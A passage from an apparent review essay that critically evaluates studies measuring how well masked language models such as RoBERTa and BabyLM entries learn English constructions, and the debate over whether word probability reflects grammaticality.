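Still, 31 sentences is a small sample, and a model that failed on 9% of such sentences would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right. The test also seems easier than the main one. In the follow-up, Rozner and colleagues found that the smaller version of BERT also got all 31 right. Two models trained on little text picked the right "that" about 70% of the time, although they did worse than chance at separating causal excess from the other constructions. A model can evidently connect "so" with the right clause before it has learned that the clause makes "so" obligatory.

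A model that had learned only the grammatical link between "so" and its "that" would pass the test, because the two words belong together grammatically whichever event caused which. Rozner and colleagues therefore go too far when they also take the result as a sign that RoBERTa captures the causal meaning of the construction.

### Affective and epistemic sentences

Global affinity cannot separate affective from epistemic sentences, because "so" is optional in both and neither has a fixed slot. Hiding the adjective doesn't help, since "I was so ___ that I saw you" could contain either "happy" or "certain".

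Zhou and colleagues' perceptrons did separate the two, with up to 84.3% accuracy. The best result came from the vector of the adjective alone, which was the worst input for recognising causal excess. Rozner and colleagues point out that the perceptron may only have learned to recognise adjectives of feeling. Using different adjectives for training and testing would not prevent this, because the vectors of "happy" and "proud" probably share something that the vector of "certain" lacks.

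They tried to do better with local affinity. For each sentence, they took seven words (the first subject and verb, "so", the adjective, "that", and the second subject and verb) and calculated the affinity matrix, a grid of 49 numbers. They put global affinities on the diagonal, which would otherwise contain only zeros. They then used UMAP, which places items with similar numbers close together on a flat map, to see whether the two kinds of sentence would form separate groups. The two kinds did not form separate groups when all 49 numbers were used.

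So Rozner and colleagues averaged the matrices for each kind of sentence, found the five cells where the averages differed most, and redrew the map using only those five. This time the groups mostly separated. But the procedure is close to circular, because choosing the cells that differ most and then mapping the same sentences makes some separation likely even if the constructions don't really differ. If the 49 cells were independent, one would expect two or three to differ at the usual 5% significance level by chance. There were also only 26 affective and 14 epistemic sentences, because the method only works when all seven words are single tokens.

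A further difficulty is that three of the five cells are on the diagonal. These are the global affinities of "that", "so" and a verb, so only two cells measure the effect of one word on another. The adjective is also part of the input when the model predicts "that" or "so", and "happy" and "certain" could easily lead to different probabilities for the words around them. If so, the map would reflect the class of the adjective. Rozner and colleagues raise this objection against the perceptrons, and it also weakens their suggestion that the predictions may distinguish the constructions even without access to the adjective's identity.

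An earlier version of the paper shows how unstable the result is. Rozner and colleagues used 26 affective and 14 epistemic sentences in both versions, but of the three largest differences they name in the earlier one, only the difference for "that" is also in the top three of the published version. Each version lists five sentences as being on the border between the groups or on the wrong side of it, and no sentence appears on both lists. The earlier version concludes that the constructions "are distinguished", while the published one concludes that the model's predictions "may be able to" distinguish them.

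Some of the labels are also doubtful. Zhou and colleagues classify "afraid" as epistemic in a sentence about a prisoner who fears that other inmates want to kill him. The earlier version of the RoBERTa paper calls that sentence unclear because being afraid is a feeling as well as a belief. "I am so optimistic that I made the best choice" raises the same question. A fair test would choose the cells using one set of sentences and check them on another, but splitting the 14 epistemic sentences in half would leave only seven to check, some with disputed labels.

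## How well does it work for other constructions and for models trained on less text?

The "so ... that" test suits global affinity unusually well, because the causal excess construction has one fixed word and Zhou and colleagues had already collected look-alike sentences in which that word is optional. Rozner and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on six constructions with other fixed words, on idioms, and on two constructions with open slots. In a second study, they repeated the tests on models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears.

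### Fixed words in six constructions

The sentences came from CoGS, a corpus that Claire Bonial and Harish Tayyar Madabushi published in 2024. It has about 50 examples of each of ten constructions, and six of the ten have at least one fixed word. These are the average global affinities of the fixed words that Rozner and colleagues give in the June 2025 preprint of their second study, which included the same model:

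| Construction | Example | Sentences | Average global affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let-alone | "None of these arguments is particularly strong, let alone conclusive" | 51 | "let" 0.985, "alone" 0.996 |
| Comparative correlative | "The more the merrier" | 54 | "the" 0.989 |
| Much-less | "He has not been put on trial, much less found guilty" | 50 | "much" 0.935, "less" 0.991 |
| Causative-with | "She loaded the truck with books" | 50 | "with" 0.950 |
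| Way-manner | "We made our way home" | 54 | "way" 0.848 |
| Conative | "He kicked at the ball" | 51 | "at" 0.434 |

The conative describes an action aimed at something without implying that it succeeded. "At" scores low because other words, such as "over", also fit after "kicked". BERT's large version gave "at" a higher average probability than RoBERTa did, 0.573, although it scored lower on most of the other words. This doesn't make BERT better at the conative, because no particular probability is the right answer when several words are correct.

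These averages are weaker evidence than the "so" result, because the test had no matching sentences in which the same word was optional. This hardly matters for "let" and "alone", since few other patterns would put them in the middle of a sentence. It matters more for "with", because a model would probably also predict that word in "She washed the truck with soap", where it introduces a tool in a different construction. The 0.950 average therefore shows that RoBERTa predicts the right preposition, but not that it distinguishes loading a truck with books from washing it with soap.

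### Literal and figurative idioms

Idioms allow a kind of comparison that CoGS does not, because the same phrase can be used both figuratively and literally. In "spill the beans", no other word can replace "beans" if the phrase means revealing a secret, but "water" or many other words can if it describes an accident in a kitchen. Rozner and colleagues therefore expected the words of an idiom to have higher global affinity in figurative uses. RoBERTa's AUC on MAGPIE, the collection of labelled idioms, was 0.71, far below the 0.994 it reached for "so".

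The test scored 113,790 individual words in about 45,000 sentences. The AUC of 0.71 covers only sentences of at least ten words and idiom words of at least four letters, a restriction meant to ensure enough context and exclude words like "the". Without it, the AUC was 0.69.

Averages for single phrases help to explain the modest result:

| Phrase | Figurative uses | Literal uses |
|---|---|---|
| "nuts and bolts" | 0.90 (30 sentences) | 0.84 (17 sentences) |
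| "turn someone's head" | 0.37 (7 sentences) | 0.74 (124 sentences) |
| "join the club" | 0.20 (6 sentences) | 0.49 (118 sentences) |

"Nuts and bolts" behaves as expected, but only by a small margin. It is a set phrase even when it refers to hardware, so its words are easy to predict in either sense. The literal use of "turn someone's head" ("she turned her head") is familiar, while the figurative use, meaning to sway someone's judgment, is rare. Many of the figurative examples of "join the club" are quoted speech with little context, where "Join the group" would fit just as well. The literal examples tend to be longer, and some don't contain the exact phrase because MAGPIE also counts sentences about a player "joining a new club".

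Some of the labels are also wrong. The highest-scoring example of "in black and white" labeled literal describes a film's characters as starkly drawn in black and white, which is figurative.

Another problem is that the AUC pools all the phrases. It compares a figurative use of one idiom with a literal use of another, and some idioms have more predictable words than others in both senses. If most figurative sentences contained a phrase that scores 0.9 in either sense, and most literal ones a phrase that scores 0.4 in either sense, the AUC would be high even though meaning made no difference to either phrase's score. Pooling could also hide a real difference. A better test would compare the two uses of each phrase separately. Rozner and colleagues plotted the averages for the 203 phrases with at least five examples of each use, but they did not report how many had a higher figurative average.

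### Phrases like "day after day"

The noun-preposition-noun construction has no fixed words, so a model has to learn noun repetition as a general pattern. To test this, Rozner and colleagues drew 100 singular nouns at random from RoBERTa's vocabulary, put each on both sides of "upon", "after", "by" and "to", and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a sentence around each of the 400 phrases. One of them, Cory Shain, rated how natural each sentence sounded on a scale from 1 to 5 without seeing RoBERTa's scores. The researchers then hid one of the two nouns in each phrase at a time.

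In the March 2025 preprint, Rozner and colleagues kept only 295 sentences because GPT-4 had often failed to produce the requested phrase, especially with "to". Of these, 162 had a rating of 4 or 5. The published version has many more usable sentences with "to" and adds a second set built from nouns that had never appeared in the pattern.

| Preposition | Preprint: correct form | Preprint: rated 4 or 5 | Published: rated 4 or 5 | Published, unseen nouns: rated 4 or 5 |
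|---|---|---|---|---|
| upon | 97 | 64 | 65 | 51 |
| after | 81 | 59 | 73 | 54 |
| by | 97 | 32 | 52 | 34 |
| to | 20 | 7 | 54 | 32 |
| Total | 295 | 162 | 244 | 171 |

RoBERTa usually gave the repeated noun a high probability. For "manuscript after manuscript", it gave each noun a probability of 0.997. Its failures are often reasonable. In a sentence about a factory "implementing automation after automation", the first noun scored 0.98 and the second only 0.017, because RoBERTa gave higher probabilities to "WWII", "1950" and "1945". A factory can implement automation after 1950, but a date doesn't fit in place of the first noun, which is followed by "after automation". The same thing happened in several other natural-sounding sentences with "after".

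The second set of nouns tests whether RoBERTa had simply memorised common phrases like "day after day". Rozner and colleagues searched the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection about five times the size of RoBERTa's training data, and kept only the 91 nouns that never occurred there in the pattern with any of the four prepositions. The Pile probably includes most of RoBERTa's training data, although spot checks failed to find some of it. Scores were lower than before, but most phrases with "upon" still scored high, and more than half of those with "after" scored at least 0.9. Even "resettlement to resettlement" scored 0.984 and 0.960. RoBERTa is very unlikely to have memorised these phrases, so it must have learned something general about repeating the noun.

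It is less clear how closely RoBERTa's rule matches the English one. Sentences with low ratings scored lower on average, as they should, but "ambiguity by ambiguity", which got the lowest possible rating, scored 0.991 and 0.962. RoBERTa seems to extend the pattern to some nouns that a speaker would reject. It does not copy every noun, though, since "ire to ire" scored close to zero.

Rozner and colleagues also note that phrases with "by" and "to" scored lower than those with "upon" and "after". They take this as agreement with the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who had described "to" as only partly productive in this construction, meaning that speakers don't freely use it with new nouns. Their second study, which used a new set of 100 nouns, weakens the point. RoBERTa's average for acceptable phrases was 0.952 with "upon", 0.942 with "to", 0.827 with "after" and 0.725 with "by". Rozner and colleagues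 suggest that "to" may have done better because the new nouns were simpler. If the choice of nouns can move "to" from near the bottom to near the top, the ranking of prepositions is weak evidence of how productive each one is.

### From one word to a class of words

In the open slot of the comparative correlative, which accepts any comparative, the probability of the original word is of little use. A model that gave "more" 0.3 and spread the other 0.7 over comparatives would have learned the restriction perfectly. Rozner and colleagues therefore measured what share of the model's likely predictions were comparatives:

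1. Hide the comparative and list RoBERTa's predictions from most to least probable.
2. Go down the list until the probabilities add up to at least 98%, and discard the rest.
3. Put each remaining word into the sentence and have spaCy, a program that labels parts of speech, decide whether it is a comparative.
4. Calculate the share of comparatives.

For example, a model might fill the blank in "The ___ you practise, the better you play" with "more", "longer", "harder" or "way", at invented probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.015. These add up to 0.985, so the list ends there. Three of the four words are comparatives, or 75%. Weighted by probability, the share is 0.97 out of 0.985, or about 98%. The first paper describes the score as a percentage of the set of words, and the second as a percentage of the probability distribution. The choice could matter for a weak model, but it makes no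 difference when every word on the list is a comparative.

That was nearly always the case. The 54 comparative correlatives in CoGS have 108 such slots, and in 99 of them the original word is a single token. RoBERTa scored 100% on 95 of these and above 99% on three more. It scored 86% on the remaining slot, the last word of "The higher up the nicer!", where its top ten predictions included "ladder" and "mountain". "The higher up the ladder!" is a good exclamation too, so even this is hardly a mistake.

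This is convincing evidence that RoBERTa restricts the slot to comparatives, but it leaves some doubt about how broad the class is. In the second study, Rozner and colleagues found that RoBERTa's most probable 2.6 words, on average, covered 80% of the probability, so the score depends heavily on a few words. A model that had learned only that "more", "better" and some other common comparatives go in the slot could score very well, even if it had not learned that "nicer" and "fuzzier" are equally possible. The 98% cut-off helps somewhat because it includes less likely words.

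SpaCy could also inflate the score. It tags each word within the full sentence, so it may label a word a comparative only because of its position in the construction. Rozner and colleagues raise this problem for the second study, but it could also affect the first, which used the same procedure with a better version of spaCy. The risk is greater for weaker models, whose lists run to hundreds of words, than for RoBERTa, whose lists were mostly short and full of obvious comparatives.

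### Models trained on a child's share of text

Rozner and colleagues cite estimates that children probably encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while RoBERTa trained on about 30 billion. RoBERTa's success shows that English text contains the cues for these constructions, but not that the words a child encounters include enough of those cues.

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words of text in one track and 10 million in another. Its standard 100-million-word corpus contains transcripts of children's conversations, telephone calls, subtitles from children's television, simplified Wikipedia articles and part of the British National Corpus. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) explains that the organisers chose this size to match what an English-speaking child hears up to about age 12. The limit applies to the size of the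 training text, and most models go through that text several times.

Rozner and colleagues tested eight models from the 2024 competition: the winner and three other masked models from each track. GPT-BERT won both tracks. It learns to predict both hidden words and next words with the same network, so researchers can run it as a masked model. The table compares it with RoBERTa and with LTG-BERT, whose 10-million-word version was one of the weakest of the eight.

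| Test | RoBERTa-large, 30 billion words | GPT-BERT, 100 million | GPT-BERT, 10 million | LTG-BERT, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal excess or not (AUC) | 0.994 | 0.935 | 0.852 | 0.411 |
| "So" linked to the right "that" | 100% | 93.5% | 87.1% | 67.7% |
| Figurative or literal idiom (AUC) | 0.692 | 0.553 | 0.417 | 0.366 |
| "let" / "alone" | 0.985 / 0.996 | 0.947 / 0.942 | 0.453 / 0.532 | 0.002 / 0.002 |
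| "much" / "less" | 0.935 / 0.991 | 0.623 / 0.522 | 0.059 / 0.026 | 0.056 / 0.028 |
| "with" | 0.950 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.291 |
| "way" | 0.848 | 0.628 | 0.321 | 0.242 |
| "at" | 0.434 | 0.191 | 0.107 | 0.052 |
| "the" (comparative correlative) | 0.989 | 0.916 | 0.858 | 0.309 |
| Comparatives in the open slot | 99.9% | 99.7% | 96.4% | 30.7% |
| Noun "upon" noun | 0.944 | 0.813 | 0.177 | 0.003 |

GPT-BERT, which was trained on about a three-hundredth as much text as RoBERTa, came close to it on "so", "let alone", "with" and both parts of the comparative correlative, but fell well behind on "much less" and on idioms. Rozner and colleagues conclude that the amount of language a child encounters is enough for a model to learn many constructions, including ones that look alike.

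That holds for the amount of text, but competitors could choose their own texts, and GPT-BERT's included educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like passages written by a larger language model. A model that learns from such passages may indirectly benefit from the far greater amount of text used to train the larger model. LTG-BERT's 100-million-word version avoids this problem because it was trained only on the standard corpus. It reached an AUC of 0.842 for "so", put 96.5% comparatives in the open slot and averaged 0.657 on "upon" phrases, but scored only 0.439 for "let" and 0.385 for "alone". The main conclusion therefore holds without machine-written text, but in a weaker form. The gap between the two models doesn't show how much that text helped GPT-BERT, because their designs and training methods also differ.

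A model's design can matter more than a tenfold increase in training text. GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words had a higher AUC for "so" than every other model trained on 100 million. One of those models, trained on the standard corpus plus answers from a Reddit forum, scored 0.465. LTG-BERT learned causal excess from much the same corpus, so this score does not show that the text lacked the cues for it.

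The noun-preposition-noun figures cover acceptable phrases that never occurred in GPT-BERT's training text, but only those with "upon", the preposition it scored best on. For unseen acceptable phrases with other prepositions, its 100-million-word version averaged 0.702 with "to", 0.572 with "after" and 0.551 with "by". The check for unseen phrases was also looser than in the first study. It excluded only exact phrases that had occurred, so the model could have seen the same noun in the pattern with another preposition.

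For the comparatives, Rozner and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 98% to 85% because the weaker models spread their probability over so many words. One model needed 818 words on average to reach even 80%. They remark that some models seem to have learned the class of the open slot better than the fixed word "the". LTG-BERT with 100 million words, for instance, scored 96.5% on the class and 0.692 on "the". But these numbers are hard to compare, because hundreds of comparatives count as correct for the open slot and only one word counts as correct for the fixed one.

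### What a score below chance may mean

Two of the eight models had an AUC below 0.5 for "so", and seven did for idioms. The two cases probably have different explanations.

For "so", the AUCs were 0.465 and 0.411. With 193 causal excess sentences and 95 others, random scoring would typically give an AUC within about 0.036 of 0.5, so 0.465 is consistent with chance. The small LTG-BERT's 0.411 is about two and a half times that distance from 0.5, which suggests a slight real tendency to rank the sentences backwards. One possible but untested explanation is that people often say "so happy" and "so proud", while many of the causal excess sentences contain rarer adjectives like "abrupt". A model that has learned which adjectives often follow "so", but not that a "that" clause can make "so" obligatory, would then give "so" a higher probability in the wrong sentences.

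The idiom results rest on 74,261 words, so chance cannot explain them. The worst classifier has an AUC of 0.34, and reversing its predictions would make it almost as accurate as RoBERTa. Rozner and colleagues suggest that the models have not yet learned most idioms. Figurative uses are rare, and their words don't fit the surrounding topic in the usual way, so a model that hasn't learned the idiom gives them low probability. When "nuts and bolts" is used literally, as in a list with steel stock and screws, the topic alone makes "bolts" likely. People also learn many idioms late, after other constructions.

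The reversed classifier would separate the two uses without any knowledge of idioms, because it would label a phrase figurative when its words seem out of place. This is a good reason to fix the direction of a test in advance. A researcher who could reverse it after seeing the labels would never report an AUC below 0.5, and a model that had learned no idioms could look almost as good as RoBERTa.

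An AUC close to 0.5 is hard to interpret, because a model that starts at 0.34 and rises to about 0.69 as it learns more idioms must pass through 0.5 on the way. GPT-BERT's 0.553 could mean that it knows almost nothing about the idioms, or equally that it gives high probabilities to the idioms it has learned and low ones to those it hasn't. BERT's smaller version, trained on about 3 billion words, had a similar AUC of 0.568. Looking at each idiom separately, and at how often it occurs in the training text, would distinguish the two explanations.

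### The link with general benchmark scores

Rozner and colleagues also report that models that do better on the construction tests tend to do better on the competition's own benchmarks. These include choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, language-understanding tasks and questions about the everyday world. They correlated the eight models' scores on each construction test with the models' benchmark averages, and the mean correlation across tests was 0.78 (standard deviation 0.12). They call this evidence that learning constructions "may be functionally relevant", that is, useful for other tasks.

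Eight models are very few for such a claim. With eight independent models, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.96, and these eight are not fully independent, since several are versions of the same design. Some of the correlations also depend on one model. For the probability of "much", their figures give a correlation of 0.79 with all eight models but only 0.29 without the larger GPT-BERT, the only model to score above 0.23. The correlation for "so" barely changes, from 0.80 with that model to 0.79 without it.

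Even a firm correlation would have a simpler explanation, which is that a well-designed network trained on well-chosen text tends to do better at everything, including constructions. The benchmark average also includes grammar tests, so some correlation is expected. Testing whether knowing constructions helps with other tasks would require changing how well a model learns them while keeping the rest of its training the same.

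### Why "much less" lags behind "let alone"

"Let alone" and "much less" mean nearly the same thing in sentences like "He has not been put on trial, much less found guilty". The larger GPT-BERT assigned the words of "let alone" probabilities of about 0.94, but those of "much less" only 0.62 and 0.52. The smaller GPT-BERT and the larger LTG-BERT show the same pattern with lower probabilities. Four of the eight models assigned slightly higher probabilities to "much less", but none of those four gave any of the words more than about 0.10, so they had learned neither phrase.

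The gap may arise because "much less", though the more common pair of words, seems to be used less often as the construction. Rozner and colleagues counted 765 occurrences of "much less" in the larger GPT-BERT's training text, compared with 439 of "let alone". But "much less" often has its ordinary meaning, as in "John worked much less than Mary". To estimate how many occurrences were true uses of the construction, they counted those where RoBERTa gave both words a global affinity of at least 0.9. Almost all the cases of "let alone" passed, but only 100 of "much less", or about 13%. By this count, the training text contained more than four times as many true uses of "let alone" as of "much less", along with many misleading examples of "much less".

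The explanation is plausible, but the count relies on the same measure whose results it is meant to explain. The rule probably misses some true uses, and more of them for "much less" than for "let alone". In CoGS, where every sentence is a true use, RoBERTa gave "much" an average probability of 0.935, compared with 0.985 for "let" and 0.996 for "alone". A cut-off of 0.9 is therefore stricter for "much less", which makes the difference in frequency look larger than it is.

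*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* later checked 100 occurrences each of "let alone" and "much less" by hand in another corpus, COCA, a large collection of contemporary American English. All 100 cases of "let alone" were true uses of the construction, as were 44 of the 100 cases of "much less". Given the small sample, the share of true uses among all occurrences of "much less" in COCA is probably between 35% and 54%.

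The figures of 13% and 44% do not directly conflict, because they come from different texts. GPT-BERT's training text probably has more everyday speech and simple prose than COCA, and "much less" in the sense of "let alone" is rather formal. Both phrases were also only a little over half as frequent in GPT-BERT's text as in COCA. But if 44% of GPT-BERT's 765 examples of "much less" were true uses, there would be about 337 of them, compared with 439 for "let alone". That gap is too small to explain much of the delay, so the other 428 examples, in which "much less" means something else, would have to account for most of it. Checking 100 of the 765 by hand would settle which figure is right for GPT-BERT's text.

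The same paper provides some independent evidence that frequency matters. It is mainly about whether models know what such phrases mean, but it also reports global affinities for four of them in 12 masked models. The test sentences follow templates such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one".

| Phrase | Occurrences in COCA per billion tokens | True uses among 100 checked | Estimated true uses per billion | Global affinity in BERT-base | Range in 12 models |
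|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "let alone" | 8,631 | 100 | 8,311–8,631 | 0.999 | 0.987–0.999 |
| "much less" | 13,184 | 44 | 4,570–7,089 | 0.987 | 0.980–0.999 |
| "not to mention" | 8,803 | 38 | 2,561–4,207 | 0.933 | 0.609–0.999 |
| "never mind" | 2,974 | 31 | 677–1,209 | 0.502 | 0.418–0.963 |

BERT-base ranks the phrases in the same order as human readers' estimates of their true uses. "Never mind" is by far the rarest and has the lowest affinity in nine of the 12 models. In the other three, "not to mention" scores lowest. We can't separate the effect of rarity from that of ambiguity with these four phrases, because the rarer ones also have a larger share of misleading uses. "Let alone" and "much less" score almost the same in all 12 models, which were trained on at least 3 billion words. Their scores differ noticeably only in models whose training text contains each phrase a few hundred times.

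## Why should a word's probability count as evidence of grammatical knowledge?

An ungrammatical word can be more probable than a grammatical one. Noam Chomsky illustrated the difference between probability and grammaticality in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Hardly anyone could have met either before, yet English speakers accept the first as grammatical and reject the second. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) quote Chomsky's prediction that a list of word sequences ranked by how closely they approximate English statistically would have "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

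Global affinity is a probability, so it has the same problem. If a researcher hid "green" in Chomsky's sentence, a model that was not trained on the sentence would give the word a very low score, even though the sentence is grammatical. RoBERTa may have memorised the sentence because it is now so famous, in which case the score would be high, but again for a reason unrelated to grammar. Researchers therefore need an argument for treating a high score for "so" as evidence of grammatical knowledge.

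### The sceptics' case

Lan, Chemla and Katzir's *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* gives an example of each kind of mismatch. After "John would like to eat a freshly made", the word "splat" is grammatical but very unlikely. After "The keys to the cabinet", the word "is" is likely but ungrammatical, because the verb has to agree with "keys". People make this mistake too, mostly when they are distracted or in a hurry. Lan and colleagues argue that a network's preference for "is" must reflect faulty knowledge, because haste cannot explain it. This is a fair objection to treating the network as a speaker. It is weaker if the network is treated as a model of written English, since English texts contain this mistake and an accurate model should give it some probability.

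Lan and colleagues also doubt that current models have any notion of grammaticality apart from probability. Roni Katzir had earlier called the distinction "entirely foreign" to such models, a phrase Hu and colleagues quote. Lan and colleagues still use probabilities where the grammatical continuation ought to be far more probable on any sensible view, and they regard the network as a rough proxy for some better future learner. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) develops the same idea.

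Lan and colleagues tested seven models, from small networks trained on speech to children up to GPT-3 and GPT-j, on the sentence "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon". The sentence is grammatical because "who" supplies the missing object of both "met" and "annoy". Adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical, yet all seven models preferred that version. Over 6,624 variations on the sentence, GPT-3 did best, with 71.6% correct, but it was right only 40.9% of the time on a related pattern. Lan and colleagues report no evidence of the right pattern even after allowing for a possible strong general preference for an object after "annoy". Newer models may well do better, but the test was meant to show what a learner could extract from about as much text as a child encounters. One of the models improved considerably after retraining on text with many added examples, which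 suggests that ordinary text contains too few.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, raise a different objection while defending an earlier finding that three language models did little better than chance when asked whether sentences were grammatical. Jennifer Hu and others had replied that such models do much better if one compares the probabilities of two paired sentences. Leivada and colleagues consider this a double standard, because people can judge a sentence without a second one beside it. If probability reveals grammaticality, they argue, some threshold should separate all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found classified 60% of the sentences correctly for one model and 58% for another. In a further analysis of 13 models, the figure was between 55% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

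Wang's *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* reports a similar gap for sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The mouse that the cat chased escaped". GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 gave different probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical versions but did not reproduce native speakers' categorical judgments.

### Messages and mistakes

Hu and colleagues accept that probability and grammaticality are different things. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether they express it grammatically:

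$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here $s$ is the sentence, $m$ is a message, and $g$ is 1 if the writer follows the rules of the language and 0 if they make a mistake. The formula adds up all the ways someone could come to write $s$, covering every message they might have had in mind, with or without a mistake.

The account assumes that each message has only one grammatical wording. A message in the everyday sense can have more than one, since "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of wording as part of the message, so these two sentences count as two messages.

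They also assume that mistakes are rare and that a faulty sentence usually resembles the one the writer intended. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of a mistake, and $K$ the number of different mistakes that are possible at that point. For a grammatical sentence $s$ with message $m$, and an ungrammatical sentence $s'$ that is one mistake away from it, this gives roughly

$$P(s) \approx (1-\varepsilon)\,P(m), \qquad P(s') \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,P(m)$$

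as long as no other message is a likely source of $s'$. Both expressions contain $P(m)$, so dividing one by the other removes the message and leaves only the cost of the mistake. This is why a minimal pair can reveal grammatical knowledge when a single probability can't. With two unrelated sentences, the messages don't cancel, and a common message with a mistake in it can easily be more probable than a rare one without.

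Their main example combines "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight possible strings are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People on Earth have more reason to mention one moon than several, and GPT-2's probabilities reflect this. The grammatical strings were more probable on average, but GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

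The example also shows that fair pairs are hard to define. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, and Hu and colleagues count them among their seven minimal pairs. But someone who writes "The moon emerge" more likely meant "The moon emerges" than "The moons emerge". The two strings then have different messages, so GPT-2's preference isn't evidence against its grammatical knowledge. Hu and colleagues make the same point with another pair, "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but sentences about "he" are so much more common than sentences about Cordelia that a good model might prefer the second.

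### Testing the account on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from their account and tested them on about 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They used four left-to-right models: GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for English, and two comparable models for Chinese.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| When the grammatical sentence of a pair is more probable, so is its ungrammatical partner, because they share a message | Strong correlation in both languages, generally weaker for pairs less similar in meaning |
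| The more a mistake lowers a sentence's probability, the more it lowers people's ratings of the sentence | Correlation in both languages, weaker for less similar pairs only in English |
| Probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up and pooled | AUC of at most 0.75, though the models preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of intact pairs |

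Hu and colleagues measured how similar two sentences were in meaning by having another model turn each sentence into a vector and calculating the distance between the vectors. The human ratings came from earlier studies in which people rated example sentences from linguistics articles and a Chinese syntax textbook, one at a time, on a seven-point scale. Some of the published pairs contained sentences with little in common. One matched a sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most.

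Of the several corrections to the raw probability tried on the pooled sentences, two worked best. One divided the probability by the number of tokens, and the other also took account of how common each token is. No correction brought the AUC above 0.75.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a model with perfect grammar could have such a low AUC. Suppose that writers make a mistake in 1% of sentences and that 1,000 different mistakes are possible in each sentence. A sentence with one particular mistake is about 100,000 times, or five powers of ten, less probable than the correct version. Suppose also that the probabilities of messages follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of five powers of ten. The model would give the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in every pair, but its AUC for the pooled sentences would be only 0.76.

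Even a model with perfect grammar would have no single probability threshold separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Leivada and colleagues are right that no such threshold exists, but its absence doesn't show that a model lacks grammar. People can judge single sentences because they can set aside how likely anyone is to say them, whereas a raw probability depends on that likelihood.

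The results are weaker as positive evidence of grammatical knowledge. The two sentences of a pair share nearly all their words, so a program that used only word frequencies would also give them correlated probabilities. A model with no grammar would also fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they are pooled. The 80% accuracy on pairs and the correlation with human ratings are better evidence.

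The account also doesn't explain the 20% of pairs in which the models preferred the ungrammatical sentence. Some of these pairs may have messages that don't match, like the moon example, while in others the models may simply have got the grammar wrong. To avoid blaming the pair for every failure, researchers would have to decide which pairs are well matched before seeing the models' answers.

### From whole sentences to a single gap

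Hu and colleagues scored whole sentences with left-to-right models, so their results do not directly apply to global affinity. The argument below is an inference from their work that extends their formula to a masked word. Neither they nor Rozner and colleagues make this argument.

Suppose that all of a masked model's predictions came from one joint distribution, meaning a single consistent set of probabilities for whole sentences. (Real masked models only approximate this.) Let $c$ be a sentence with a gap, and $c[w]$ the same sentence with the word $w$ in the gap. The definition of conditional probability then gives

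$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{P(c[w])}{\sum_{v \in V} P(c[v])}$$

The global affinity of "so" in "It was so big that it fell over" is the probability of that sentence divided by the total probability of all its one-word variants, such as "It was very big that it fell over" and "It was too big that it fell over".

Anything that affects all the variants equally cancels out. If the thing that fell over were a llama, every variant would be much less probable, but the score of "so" would barely change. Sentence length and rare words elsewhere in the sentence cancel out in the same way, but they strongly affect the raw probabilities that Leivada and colleagues tried to separate with a threshold.

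The formula also links the score to minimal pairs, because the ratio between the scores of "so" and "very" in the same gap equals the ratio between the probabilities of the two complete sentences. Global affinity therefore compares the original sentence with every one-word variant at once. A score above 0.5 means that the original word is more probable than all the other words combined.

Differences in message between the variants do not cancel, however. How much they matter depends on whether the rivals are grammatical.

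In "It was ___ big that it fell over", hardly any word but "so" is grammatical. Let the probability of the message be $p$, and suppose again that writers make mistakes 1% of the time. They then write the sentence correctly with probability $0.99p$. All the faulty versions together have a probability of $0.01p$, and those with a wrong word in this gap are only some of them. The score of "so" is therefore at least 0.99, whatever the value of $p$. (A rival can pick up a little more probability as a slip for another sentence. "It was very big that it fell over", for instance, might be a slip for "It was very big and it fell over". This would matter only if the other sentence were enormously more common, and Hu and colleagues assume that such cases are unusual.)

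In "I was ___ certain that I saw you", many words are grammatical, and each gives the sentence a slightly different meaning. If people wrote "quite certain" 40% of the time, "very certain" 30%, "so certain" 20% and "almost certain" 10%, the score of "so" would be 0.2. A model with perfect grammar would give "so" the same low score, because the score reflects how often writers choose "so" over the other words.

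### Why one threshold can work for "so"

This reasoning suggests why Rozner and colleagues could separate causal excess sentences from the others with any threshold between 0.6 and 0.9. In causal excess sentences, almost no word other than "so" is grammatical, which pushes its score towards 1. Words such as "very" are also grammatical in the other sentences and take some of the probability, so the score for "so" stays well below 1 unless writers overwhelmingly prefer it.

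It also explains errors such as "I was so confident that I made changes on my own", where "very" would also be grammatical but would change the meaning. The low score for "so" in that sentence doesn't show that the model would accept "It was very big that it fell over".

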